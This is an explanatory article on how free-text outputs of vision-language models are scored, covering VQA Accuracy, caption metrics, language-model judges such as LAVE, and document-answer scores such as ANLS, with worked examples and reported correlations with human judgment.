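# Measuring the quality of vision-language model outputs beyond accuracy: captions, visual answers and document answers

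## What do vision-language models write, and how is it normally scored?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about them and read scanned paperwork. Their free-text replies are hard to score because two correct descriptions of the same picture can use different words. Researchers still need a number for each piece of text to compare two models or check whether a new version improves on the last. Most of the standard scores date from between 2002 and 2019 and were designed for translations, one-line captions or answers of a word or two.

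### Four kinds of output

An image caption describes a picture, usually in a sentence, with no question to narrow the subject. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), a paper on scoring captions, gives "An eagle is perched among trees" as a sample caption for a photograph of a bald eagle.

In visual question answering (VQA), the model receives a photograph and a question about it. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) reprints one such question, "How is the veggies being cut?" Ten people answered it, and their most common answer was "diced".

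Questions about documents work the same way, except that the image shows a page, a form or a receipt, and the model usually has to read the words on it. For example, the image might be a scanned invoice, the question "What is the total due?", and the answer "$1,482.50".

An explanation gives the reasons for an answer. The paper that introduced the best-known VQA dataset includes the sample question "Does it appear to be rainy?" A model might answer "no" and add, in an invented example, "The sky is clear and nobody outside is carrying an umbrella."

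### References and judges

The text being evaluated is called the candidate, whichever of the four kinds it is. A reference is a text that people wrote or approved for the same image, and the candidate can be compared with it. Datasets often hold several references per image because people write such different things about the same image. For a photograph of a long-haired cow, Vedantam and colleagues collected both "A cow is standing in a field" and "This horned creature is getting his picture taken". The widely used COCO caption dataset has five captions for most images, and the VQA dataset has ten answers for every question.

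A reference-based metric scores a candidate by comparing it with one or more references. In its pure form, it ignores the image. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) does this deliberately, treating caption scoring as a comparison between texts, as in machine translation. A reference-free metric needs only the candidate and the image, plus the question if there is one. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) points out that people judge captions this way, by looking at the image and reading the text.

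A judge model is a language model or VLM that researchers prompt to score another model's output, either against reference answers or without them. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) gives a text-only language model the question, the reference answers and the candidate, and has it write a short rationale followed by a rating from 1 to 3. *Multi-modal, Multi-task, Multi-criteria Automatic Evaluation with Vision Language Models* (Oi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) gives a VLM the image and the candidate without a reference, and collects a separate rating from 1 to 5 for each of several qualities, such as correctness and fluency.

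### VQA Accuracy

The standard score for answers about photographs is VQA Accuracy, which Agrawal, Lu and colleagues introduced in *VQA* (2015) together with a dataset of about 760,000 questions. Ten people answered each question. A candidate earns credit according to how many of them gave exactly the same answer:

accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Three matching annotators are therefore enough for full marks under the short version of the formula. The official evaluation code leaves out one annotator at a time, applies the formula to each of the ten resulting groups of nine, and averages the results. Agrawal and colleagues did this to keep machine scores consistent with human ones, since a person's answer can be compared with only the other nine.

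Suppose one annotator out of ten gave the same answer as the model. Nine of the ten subsets include that person and score 1/3 each, and the remaining subset scores 0, so the average is (9 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.3. If two annotators match, eight subsets include both and score 2/3 each, while two subsets include only one and score 1/3 each, so the average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6.

| Annotators (of ten) who gave the answer | Short formula | Average over ten subsets |
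|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 |

Papers differ in which version they give. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) writes out the average in full, while *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey, gives only the short formula and calls it Top-3 accuracy. The two versions produce slightly different scores, and the difference is largest at three matches.

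In the vegetable question, four people wrote "diced", two wrote "cubed", two wrote "squares" and one wrote "with knife". A model that outputs "diced" scores 1, "cubed" or "squares" scores 0.6, "with knife" scores 0.3, and any answer that none of the ten people gave scores 0. A model's benchmark score is its mean score over all questions. For datasets with a single reference answer per question, researchers often use exact match, which scores each answer 1 or 0.

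Before comparing the candidate with the references, the code normalizes both. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, drops "a", "an" and "the", restores missing apostrophes in contractions and replaces most other punctuation with spaces. None of these steps matches a singular with its plural or a word with its synonym.

Agrawal and colleagues chose this strict scoring over softer measures of word similarity, which often group words that a VQA score has to distinguish, such as "left" and "right". They also rejected the overlap scores used in translation research because 89.32% of the answers to questions about photographs in their data were a single word, and for a single word an overlap score amounts to an exact match. Answers about documents are usually scored slightly more leniently, with average normalised Levenshtein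 similarity (ANLS), which gives credit for near-identical spelling.

### Scores for whole sentences

Captions rarely match word for word, so their metrics measure degrees of resemblance. Five names recur throughout the literature:

- BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, compares the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words, usually one to four) of the candidate with those of the references, and measures what share of the candidate's n-grams the references also contain.
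- METEOR compares single words, and accepts a match on the exact form, the stem or a synonym.
- CIDEr compares n-grams too, but gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset and averages the resemblance over all the references for the image.
- SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that a parser extracts from the two texts.
- BERTScore compares words by their contextual embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word in its sentence, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers.

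A sixth metric, ROUGE, comes from research on summarization. It measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate, which is roughly the reverse of BLEU.

The candidate caption "An eagle is perched among trees" and a human reference for the same photograph, "A bald eagle sits on a perch", share only one exact word, "eagle", so BLEU's single-word precision is 1/6. They share no run of two words, so the two-word precision is zero. BLEU multiplies its precisions for the different lengths together and takes a root, so one zero makes the whole score zero unless the user applies some smoothing. This rarely happens with totals over a whole test set, which is how BLEU was meant to be used. BLEU also penalizes very short candidates.

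METEOR also matches "perched" with "perch" because they have the same stem. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) defines the score as a combination of precision (here 2 matched words out of 6 in the candidate) and recall (2 out of 7 in the reference), with most of the weight on recall. This gives 0.29. A penalty then lowers the score by up to half if the matched words are scattered. The two matches here are not adjacent, so the full penalty applies and the score falls to about 0.14. Later versions use other weights.

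CIDEr weights each n-gram by the logarithm of the number of images divided by the number of images whose references contain it. In a set of 1,000 images, a word that occurs in the references for all of them gets log(1) = 0, and a word that occurs for only five gets log(200), about 5.3. "Eagle" therefore gets a large weight and "a" gets almost none. CIDEr also reduces words to their stems and averages over every reference, so "trees" gets some credit from another person's caption for this photograph, "A large bird standing on a tree". *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still gives the same formula for descriptions of traffic scenes.

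SPICE would find the object "eagle" in both sentences, the attribute "bald" and the relation between the eagle and its perch only in the reference, and the trees only in the candidate. Its score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over these items. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) matches each word in the candidate to the reference word with the most similar embedding, and does the same for each word in the reference. "Perched" might well pair with "sits". It then uses averages of these similarities instead of counts of exact matches.

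### Testing the metrics themselves

A metric is useful only if its scores agree with human judgments of the same texts. Researchers test this through meta-evaluation, in which they collect human judgments on a set of candidate texts, run the metric on the same set and measure the agreement. They usually measure it with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

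Suppose a person rates five captions and a metric scores them (the figures are made up):

| Caption | Human rating (1–5) | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.62 |
| B | 4 | 0.71 |
| C | 3 | 0.40 |
| D | 2 | 0.18 |
| E | 1 | 0.25 |

Kendall's tau compares the person's and the metric's rankings one pair of captions at a time. Five captions make ten pairs. The rankings order A and B differently, and also D and E, but agree on the other eight pairs. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so here it is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Papers often multiply tau by 100, so 0.6 appears as 60.

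Spearman's rho compares each caption's position in the two rankings. The human order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the metric's is 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, so four captions are one place out. The squared differences add up to 4, and the formula 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × (25 − 1)) gives 0.8. Kendall's tau for the same data is 0.6, so a tau from one paper is not directly comparable with a rho from another. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, not on the metric's scale. Human ratings on a short scale contain many ties, which the variants tau-b and tau-c handle slightly differently.

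Some studies instead report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the metric and the human majority pick the same winner. This would be 80% for the five captions, and random guessing would get 50%. A caption-level correlation compares the scores of individual captions, while a system-level correlation compares the average scores of whole models, where errors on single captions can cancel out. For system-level comparisons, researchers often use Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line.

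The way human judgments are collected varies at least as much. Mañas and colleagues had five people mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and gave it 1 if at least four approved, 0.5 if two or three did and 0 otherwise. For *CIDEr*, Vedantam and colleagues showed people a reference caption and two candidates, without the image, and had them pick the candidate closer to the reference. They chose this method because the caption most like a typical human description is often not the one people like best. Such judgments probably favour reference-based metrics, since the judges could compare the candidates only with a reference. People also disagree, so careful studies report how well human judges agree with each other alongside how well the metric agrees with them.

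### From one word to a paragraph

When VQA Accuracy appeared, the models it scored could hardly generate text. The best model in the 2015 paper was a classifier that chose from the 1,000 most frequent answers in the data, which covered 82.67% of all the answers people had given. In 2018, Jolly and colleagues still described VQA as usually a classification problem. Annotators also had instructions to write "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence". Model answers and reference answers were both short, so it was reasonable to check for an exact match.

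Models that generate text freely have no such list. According to Mañas and colleagues, by 2023 researchers had begun to test generative models on datasets the models had never trained on, so the models could not learn how the annotators phrased their answers. Current VLMs reply in sentences, or in paragraphs when a user wants detail. If one is shown the photograph of the vegetables and writes "They have been diced into small cubes", its VQA Accuracy is 0 because none of the ten annotators gave that string.

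## Why do exact-match scores misjudge free-form answers about images?

VQA Accuracy often rejects correct answers, as it did when it gave "They have been diced into small cubes" a zero. It rarely accepts wrong ones, because an answer that several annotators also gave is nearly always right.

Mañas and colleagues measured both errors in 2023. They compared VQA Accuracy with the verdicts of five human judges per answer on 22,050 answers, 2,450 from each of nine model-dataset pairs. In 3,601 cases (16.33%), at least four judges accepted the answer but VQA Accuracy was below 0.5. For a question with ten reference answers, a score that low means that at most one annotator gave the same string. The reverse error, a score above 0.5 for an answer the judges rejected, occurred in only 379 cases (1.72%), and the researchers attributed it to disagreement between their judges and the original annotators.

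### Why correct answers fail to match

The researchers then hand-sorted 400 of the wrongly rejected answers from BLIP-2 and PromptCap, whose answers were the most free-form in the study.

| Category | Example | Share of the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | "What are the sticks for?": balance, pushing, skating | 34.25% |
| Too much or too little detail, or wordiness | "Where is the hydrant?": "on the right" against "right" | 27.75% |
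| Synonym or near-synonym | "field", "plains", "grassland" | 21.0% |
| Broad or bad question, or a generic answer | "How many sheep are there?": "many" | 18.0% |
| The human judges were wrong | – | 8.25% |
| Same stem, or different formatting | "rectangular" against "rectangle" | 5.75% |
| One answer is a subcategory of the other | "playing wii" against "playing video games" | 5.0% |
| The model answered "unknown" | – | 3.75% |
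| The question could refer to several objects | "What kind of sign is this?", with several signs in view | 2.0% |

The shares add up to 125.75%, so some answers must belong to more than one category. The fifth row covers errors by the human judges, not the metric. If the judges were wrong equally often in the rest of the test set, VQA Accuracy wrongly rejected about 15% of all answers rather than 16.33%.

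Better text processing would recover only some of these. Stemming and a rule for word order would fix most of the 5.75%, and a good thesaurus many of the synonyms. The largest category is harder because "balance" and "pushing" have different meanings, yet both are reasonable answers to the question about the sticks. If the annotators wrote only one, a program that compares texts has no direct evidence that the other is also reasonable.

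### Why softer similarity does not solve the problem

BERTScore gives partial credit for closeness in meaning, but it can give a high score to a wrong answer. Agrawal and colleagues decided against soft similarity in 2015 because of this weakness. People use "left" and "right" in almost identical sentences, so "the man on the left" and "the man on the right" get a high score even though one of them must be wrong. Mañas and colleagues give a second example, "there is a dog" and "there is no dog".

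In their test, BERTScore's Spearman correlation with human judgment (times 100) was 31.47, against 60.13 for VQA Accuracy. On BLIP-2's answers to VG-QA, a dataset with one reference per question, BERTScore's correlation fell to 11.73. The researchers explain that BERTScore matches word by word and suits full sentences, whereas most answers in these datasets are a word or two. A variant that computes one embedding for the whole answer reached 56.61, still lower than exact-match VQA Accuracy.

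Soft VQA Accuracy, which takes less compute, helped slightly, reaching 63.91. It counts the character edits needed to turn one answer into the other, so "rectangle" gets most of the credit for "rectangular". It handles numbers poorly, because "2" and "3" differ by only one character, even though that character determines whether the answer to a counting question is right.

### LAVE: a language model compares the answers

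Mañas and colleagues proposed LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation), which hands the comparison to a language model that never sees the image. It works as follows:

1. The prompt describes the task, which is to rate a candidate answer from 1 to 3 against a set of reference answers. It ends with the instruction "Give the rationale before rating."
2. Eight worked examples follow, each with a question, references, a candidate, a rationale and a rating. There is one set of eight for yes/no questions and another for all other questions.
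3. A filter removes any reference answer that occurs less than 25% as often as the most common one. If nine people wrote "yes" and one wrote "no", the "no" goes. For the vegetables, "diced" occurs four times and "with knife" once, which is exactly 25%, so "with knife" stays.
4. The prompt closes with the new question, the remaining references and the candidate.
5. The model writes a rationale and then a rating. A program reads the rating *r* from the last character and converts it to a score of (*r* − 1)/2, so 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1.

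The middle rating, 2, is for incomplete or ambiguous answers. In one worked example, all the references are "sitting" and the candidate is "they are resting". The candidate gets a 2 because people who are sitting are often, but not always, resting. In another, the reference is "apple" and the candidate is "fruit", which gets a 1 because the question asked for the type of fruit.

The researchers tested these choices on a separate development set, using the open model Flan-T5 as the scorer. With all eight examples, the correlation with people was 66.74. It dropped to 59.07 with one example, 64.89 without the reference filter, and 65.57 without the rationale. The rationale helped a lot with BLIP-2's answers on VQAv2, where the ten references can conflict (67.50 with it, 58.67 without), but slightly hurt on VG-QA, where there is only one reference. Adding a human-written caption of the image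 barely changed the overall result (66.94), so they left it out. They also checked 100 examples by hand and needed to see the image to judge the answer in only 12.

The main test gave these overall correlations with human judgment:

| Score | Spearman's rho × 100 |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 31.47 |
| METEOR | 58.68 |
| VQA Accuracy | 60.13 |
| CIDEr | 63.88 |
| Soft VQA Accuracy | 63.91 |
| LAVE with Vicuna | 64.05 |
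| LAVE with Flan-T5 | 64.99 |
| LAVE with GPT-3.5 | 68.91 |

LAVE with GPT-3.5 was clearly ahead, but LAVE with either of the two open models barely beat scoring by character edits. The gain was largest on BLIP-2's answers to VG-QA, where GPT-3.5 raised the correlation from 41.19 to 60.19. The human judges often disagreed, which explains part of the remaining gap. For example, two of the five judges accepted a model's answer of "kitten" to a question about a cat's breed.

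### Where exact match still works

LAVE's advantage disappeared for BLIP, an older model tested in versions trained on one VQA dataset and applied to another. In three of BLIP's four test settings, VQA Accuracy correlated with human judgments slightly better than LAVE with GPT-3.5 did, for example 84.85 against 83.63 on VQAv2. The exception was the setting with a single reference answer per question.

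This is because BLIP was wrong more often. Its answers had an average human score of 0.53, against 0.76 for BLIP-2 and PromptCap. Exact match is good at catching wrong answers, while a language model sometimes accepts them. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted two answers that fit the topic but didn't answer the question: "sink" for "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" for "What does this device generally do?"

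Whether exact match or a language model judges answers more accurately depends on how many of the answers are correct. As an invented example, suppose exact match rejects 25% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, while a language model used as a judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 90% of the tested model's answers are correct, exact match misjudges 22.5% of all its answers and the judge misjudges 5.5%. If only 20% are correct, exact match misjudges 5% and the judge 9%. Exact match therefore becomes a worse choice as the tested models improve.

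Exact match also beat LAVE with GPT-3.5 on yes/no questions, by 91.37 to 88.40. Over a third of these questions had both "yes" and "no" among the references, which led the language model to make errors. The model also tended to accept answers such as "tile" to "Is the floor made of wood?", although the judges wanted a yes or a no.

The choice of metric mattered less for comparing models in this study. VQA Accuracy and LAVE ranked the four models in the same order on the OK-VQA dataset, although LAVE showed a smaller gap between the top two. Mañas and colleagues recommended VQA Accuracy during development, because it is fast, and LAVE for the final benchmark.

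That ranking did not stay stable with the next generation of models. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 VLMs on VQAv2, asking them to answer in short words or phrases if possible. The official scoring code gave GPT-4o 32%, but its score rose to 88% after people corrected the scoring errors. The researchers then built a scorer from GPT-4o that agreed with people at 0.95. Its ranking of the 12 models had a Spearman correlation of only 0.09 with the official ranking, so the official scores were almost no help in telling which model was better. They mostly reflected how closely a model kept to the expected format.

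### Answers of 173 words

Exact match does not work when the reference answer is a paragraph. *Fully Authentic Visual Question Answering Dataset from Online Communities* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced VQAonline, a dataset of 64,696 questions that people had posted with an image on the Stack Exchange forums. The reference answer to each question is the reply that the asker marked as accepted. These replies average 173 words, compared with 1.2 words for answers in VQAv2.

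To find out which metrics suit such answers, the researchers hired ten experts, each with at least a master's degree in a field related to one of ten topics, such as law, botany or music. Each expert rated six models' answers to 20 questions as incorrect (0), partially correct (0.5) or correct (1), giving 1,200 ratings. Experts could mark an answer correct if it made sense to them, even if it didn't resemble the reference. GPT-4V had the highest average rating, 0.76, and BLIP-2 the lowest, 0.10.

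| Metric | Pearson correlation with expert ratings |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 as judge, given the reference | 0.975 |
| METEOR | 0.971 |
| BERTScore | 0.900 |
| RefCLIP-S (compares with image and reference) | 0.892 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 0.874 |
| CLIP-S (compares with image only) | 0.662 |

These figures are much higher than LAVE's, but they come from an easier test. Chen and colleagues averaged each metric over all 200 questions for each model and correlated the averages, so each correlation uses only six data points. A metric does well on this test if it scores weak models below strong ones, and these models differed greatly in quality. METEOR came second even though it ignores negation and so cannot reliably tell a correct paragraph from one that reverses its main claim.

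The LLaMA2 judge's scores can also be far off in absolute terms. On a larger sample of about 2,000 questions, its averages ranged only from 0.53 for BLIP-2 to 0.62 for mPLUG-Owl, while the experts had given them 0.10 and 0.57. The judge ranked the two models in the same order as the experts, but a reader who saw only its scores would have thought that BLIP-2's answers were about half correct.

CLIP-S also failed when mPLUG-Owl answered without the background text that explains the question in each forum post. Its score rose from 0.72 to 0.73, while the other four metrics in that comparison fell. The model probably wrote more about what the image showed and less about what the person had asked.

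### Multiple choice is not a substitute

Zhang and colleagues objected to language-model scorers because the scorer can change. When they replaced one version of GPT-4o with a version released three months later, the scores of 12 models on another benchmark rose by 6%, although the answers and the models' ranking stayed the same. The newer version tended to give nearly correct answers 1.0 where the older one gave 0.9. They instead converted open questions into multiple-choice ones, so that a program can check the chosen letter. GPT-4o wrote plausible wrong options, and they converted or refined 9,018 questions from 20 datasets in this way.

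Multiple-choice questions solve the scoring problem by changing the task. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues tested seven VLMs on the same questions with and without answer options. Kendall's tau between the two model rankings was 0.67 on V\*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and only 0.09 on A-OKVQA, a dataset of general-knowledge questions about images. On A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL came first in multiple choice with 86.77% and last in open-ended answers with 30.26%. Phi-4 came fourth in multiple choice with 80.50% and first in open-ended answers with 51.15%.

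Some of that drop probably comes from the open-ended scoring. A language model compared each answer with a single reference, which for A-OKVQA was the correct option rewritten as a sentence. General-knowledge questions often have several good answers, and seeing the options helps the model identify the one the question setter had in mind. V\*Bench questions are mostly about small details, such as an object's colour, which leave less room for several good answers, and the rankings agreed best on that benchmark. Rosenthal and colleagues did not systematically compare their judge's scores with human judgments, and the judge belonged to the same model family as two of the models under test.

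Their other results cover only multiple choice and do not depend on a judge. They presented the same options in 48 formats, varying the labels and punctuation. LLaVA-OV scored 42.40% on A-OKVQA with lowercase labels in double brackets on separate lines, and 89.85% with capital labels followed by a dot and separated by commas. For some models, the software that splits text into tokens (the units a model reads) merges a bracket and a letter into one token, so the bare letter that the model has to output never appears as a separate token in its input. GPT-5.2-mini's score varied much less, from 67.61% to 71.81% on V\*Bench.

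Multiple-choice options can also reveal the correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small text-only language model on only the answer options from MMMU-Pro, a visual benchmark with ten options per question. Without the images or questions, the model picked the right option 51% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

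### Answer matching on current models

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the model answers freely, without options, and a second model uses the question to check whether the answer means the same as the reference. LAVE is an early example that uses a three-point scale. Matching is easier than judging without a reference because the matcher does not have to work out the correct answer itself.

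Their evidence comes from text-only questions. On mathematics problems where a program could determine the correct verdict, they measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The far larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 as a matcher but 0.72 when it judged answers without the reference. Multiple choice reached 0.26. They add that matching would have looked much less convincing two years earlier, because it depends on recent models.

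A small language model is not always a reliable judge, however. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, collected human verdicts on 3,000 wordy answers to text questions. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with people on 56% of them, and its verdicts were almost uncorrelated with theirs, while GPT-4o agreed on 84%. F1 and ROUGE-L, which count shared words, agreed on about 29%, and BERTScore on 49%. The highest agreement, 84.5%, came from a method that needs much less computation than GPT-4o. It combines a small model trained to estimate whether one text implies another with a check for whether the reference appears word for word in the answer.

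*VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines answer matching with a check of the evidence for questions about images. The open model Qwen2.5-14B receives the question, the reference and the answer, and judges the answer correct or incorrect. A second score measures how well the image regions that the tested model marked as its evidence overlap with the reference regions. The final score for each question is the geometric mean of the two, so a right answer with the wrong evidence scores low.

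Matchers seem to make most of their errors on questions without a fixed answer. For *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), one author relabelled a sample of answers without seeing the matcher's verdicts. The author's labels agreed with the matcher's on four datasets with objective answer keys. All six disagreements were on three datasets where it is harder to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The matcher was too strict in three of these cases and too lenient in the other three. This was a small check with a single annotator.

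Asking a model whether an answer matches the reference can reproduce the fault of exact match. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had GPT-4o judge whether each of 49 answers in a set of legal tasks was equivalent to the reference. GPT-4o agreed with a person on 32 and rejected the other 17, all of which the person had accepted. The rejected answers had the right general category but not the specific wording of the reference, and the person had given them an average of 7.06 out of 10. When GPT-4o instead rated the accuracy of the same answers from 0 to 10, its ratings correlated with the person's overall scores at 0.80. GPT-4o did both jobs, so the difference here came from the prompt rather than the choice of model.

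Chandak and colleagues also recommend removing or rewriting questions that aren't specific enough to have one correct answer, and they suggest that new benchmarks list several accepted answers for each question. The list for the question about the sticks would include both "balance" and "pushing."

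## How should answers to questions about documents be scored?

A question about a document usually has one right answer, and that answer usually appears on the page. Scoring is still not simple, because the model may find the answer but misread a character or write a number in another format. The standard score, ANLS, gives most of the credit to an answer that is off by a character or two, which suits names and ordinary words better than numbers.

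### How ANLS works

*Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLS for questions about signs, labels and other text in photographs. Models of the time relied on optical character recognition (OCR), error-prone software that turns an image of text into characters. For a photograph of machines made by "bongard", one system answered "zbongard". Exact match gives this answer 0, the same score as the name of a different company.

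ANLS starts from the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a normalised distance, NL, between 0 and 1. The score *s* for an answer is then:

- *s* = 1 − NL, if NL is below 0.5
- *s* = 0, if NL is 0.5 or more

If a question has several references, only the best match counts. A model's ANLS is its average *s* over all questions. "Zbongard" is one deletion away from "bongard" and has eight characters, so it scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

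The threshold separates answers that misread the right text from answers that use the wrong text. Biten and colleagues reasoned that a model whose answer is half wrong has probably picked other text in the image and should get no credit.

*DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) made ANLS the main score for questions about scanned pages, again because no OCR is perfect. Human volunteers scored 0.981 on the test questions, although only 94.36% of their answers matched a reference exactly. The best model in the paper scored 0.665. The best systems now reach about 0.98, so the benchmark no longer separates them well.

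### Numbers and full sentences

Like Soft VQA Accuracy, ANLS treats a digit as it would any other character:

| Reference | Answer | Is it right? | Edits / longer length | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,358,000 | 1358000 | Yes | 2 / 9 | 0.78 |
| 1,358,000 | 1,358,001 | No | 1 / 9 | 0.89 |
| 1358000 | 1358001 | No | 1 / 7 | 0.86 |
| 1358000 | 9358000 | No | 1 / 7 | 0.86 |

A correct answer without commas scores lower than a wrong answer with them. The answers in the last two rows get the same score, even though one is off by 1 and the other by 8 million.

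A correct answer can score 0 because it is written as a full sentence. *Where is this coming from?* (Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a letter dated "august 1, 1983". The answer "The date of the letter is August 1, 1983." scores 0, while "August 1983", which leaves out the day, scores 0.78. When an answer contains the reference word for word, its similarity is the length of the reference divided by the length of the answer. Any such answer that is at least twice as long as the reference therefore scores 0.

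These errors can mislead researchers while they are training a model. Li, Csaki and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Document Question Answering in Hungarian*, tracked models during training with questions they wrote about 54 pages of Hungarian PDFs. ANLS always rose, but accuracy, as judged by the language model Llama 3.1 405B, sometimes fell. In one comparison, accuracy fell from 0.481 before training to 0.407 or 0.426 afterwards, depending on how they had filtered the training data. They don't report ANLS figures for these runs. The drop amounts to only three or four of the 54 questions, but it was probably real, since similar training also lowered accuracy on a much larger Hungarian test set, from 0.332 to 0.285. One likely explanation is that training taught the model to imitate the form of the reference answers, which raises ANLS even when the content is wrong.

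Some scores in their examples are too high and others too low. The correct answer to one question is two national parks, Bükk and Aggtelek. A model that named Bükk and a "Bükk Region" park scored 0.69. The same model scored 0 on another question, where it answered "610 thousand" and the reference was "more than 610 thousand visitors". Llama accepted this answer, but GPT-4o rejected it because "more than" was missing. Li and colleagues chose Llama as their judge because GPT-4o graded more harshly than they did, although its rejection is arguably reasonable here.

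### ANLS\* for structured answers

Companies often want a whole record from a document, such as an invoice's date, total and list of items. *ANLS\** (Peer, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) extends ANLS to such output. It breaks the reference and the model's output into their smallest parts and compares the matching parts by ordinary ANLS. It pairs list items in the way that gives the highest score, so their order doesn't matter. It then divides the total score by the number of parts, including any that the model left out or invented.

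Suppose an invoice has a date, a total of "$1,482.50" and two items, paper and toner. A model returns the right date, the total "$1,482.60", and the items toner, paper and ink. The date and the two real items score 1 each, the total scores 1 − 1/9 = 0.89, and the invented item scores 0. ANLS\* is 3.89 / 5 = 0.78.

The wrong total lowers the model's score by only 0.02 because ANLS\* still compares numbers as text. Peer and colleagues list this among their edge cases, where "0.199999999" scores 0 against a reference of "0.2" and "31.Dec 2023" scores 0.58 against "31.12.2023". They kept this behaviour so that earlier ANLS results would stay comparable.

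### DocVQA2026: fixed rules and fixed formats

Two benchmarks from 2026 address these problems differently. DocVQA2026 prescribes the answer format and checks the answer with a program, while MMLongBench-Doc-V2 accepts any format and uses a language model to compare the meaning.

DocVQA2026 has 240 questions about eight kinds of document, including maps, comics and engineering drawings. The winning system got 60% of the test questions right (Llabrés, Serra Ortega and colleagues, 2026, *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains*). The questions can take many steps, such as following a road across a map, but a program can check the answers because they are short and exact.

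Llabrés and colleagues give two reasons for not using a judge model. A judge usually means paying for a large proprietary model and running it over the whole test set each time, which excludes researchers with small budgets and makes results harder to reproduce. Judges also accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones, which biases the measured accuracy unless researchers correct for it with extra human-labelled data.

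Their procedure has five steps:

1. The prompt prescribes the format. Dates take the form YYYY-MM-DD, units take their standard abbreviations, numbers have no thousands separators, lists use commas, and the answer contains no filler. If the document does not contain the answer, the model must reply "Unknown".
2. The program extracts the text after a fixed tag that marks the final answer. If it finds no valid answer there, the answer counts as wrong.
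3. Strict matching accepts the answer if it and the reference are quantities with the same number and unit, the same calendar date, or identical version numbers such as 1.2.3.
4. If none of the strict rules accepts the answer, the program puts both texts in lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and computes their Levenshtein similarity. A similarity above 0.9 counts as correct.
5. Each question scores 1 or 0, and the benchmark score is the average.

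The thousands separator no longer matters if the model follows the instructions, and a one-digit error in 1358000 scores 0.86 and fails. But the strict stage can only accept an answer. It never rejects one, so as Llabrés and colleagues describe the rules, a wrong number goes on to the relaxed stage and can pass there:

| Reference | Wrong answer | Similarity in the relaxed stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
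| 1358000 | 1358001 | 0.857 | Wrong |
| 1358000 USD | 1358001 USD | 0.909 | Accepted |
| 3.14 | 314 | 1 | Accepted |
| 30.2% | 3.02% | 1 | Accepted |

An answer with one wrong character passes if the longer of the two texts has at least 11 characters after the clean-up. A misplaced decimal point passes at any length, because the program removes punctuation before comparing the texts. A missing minus sign would also pass if the program treats minus signs as hyphens.

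The effect on the scores is probably small. In the validation answers published on Hugging Face, nearly all the numbers are much shorter than 11 characters. One exception is the table ID 32050020877, for which an answer with one wrong digit would score 0.909. The released scoring script may also have a safeguard against these errors, although the report describes none. The simplest fix would be to make the strict verdict final whenever both texts are numbers or dates.

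The format rules also mean that the score measures both reading and formatting, so a model that finds the right answer but omits the tag gets 0. Llabrés and colleagues defend this as realistic, since software that extracts answers automatically needs models to follow instructions. But the score alone does not show whether a model failed to read the document or failed to format its answer.

### MMLongBench-Doc-V2: a judge without the document

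MMLongBench-Doc is a 2024 benchmark of 1,082 questions about 135 PDFs, which average 47.5 pages. Its scoring used GPT-4o to extract a short answer from each response, then compared that answer with the reference as text. Zhang (2026) objects in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* that this method counted formatting differences as errors. For example, "1358000" did not match "1,358,000", and "-60.3%" did not match "60.3% decrease". The penalty was largest for lists and free text, so it also changed how systems ranked against each other. Six questions could not be scored because the program failed on their reference answers, such as "21%", which it tried to read as a whole number.

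In the new version, a judge model receives the question, the reference, the expected format and the system's full response. It decides whether the response means the same as the reference and whether the system declined to answer. Its instructions are to ignore wording, units, separators, list order and any surrounding prose. It must reject a different value, a list with missing or extra items, and a response that hedges by listing many possible answers.

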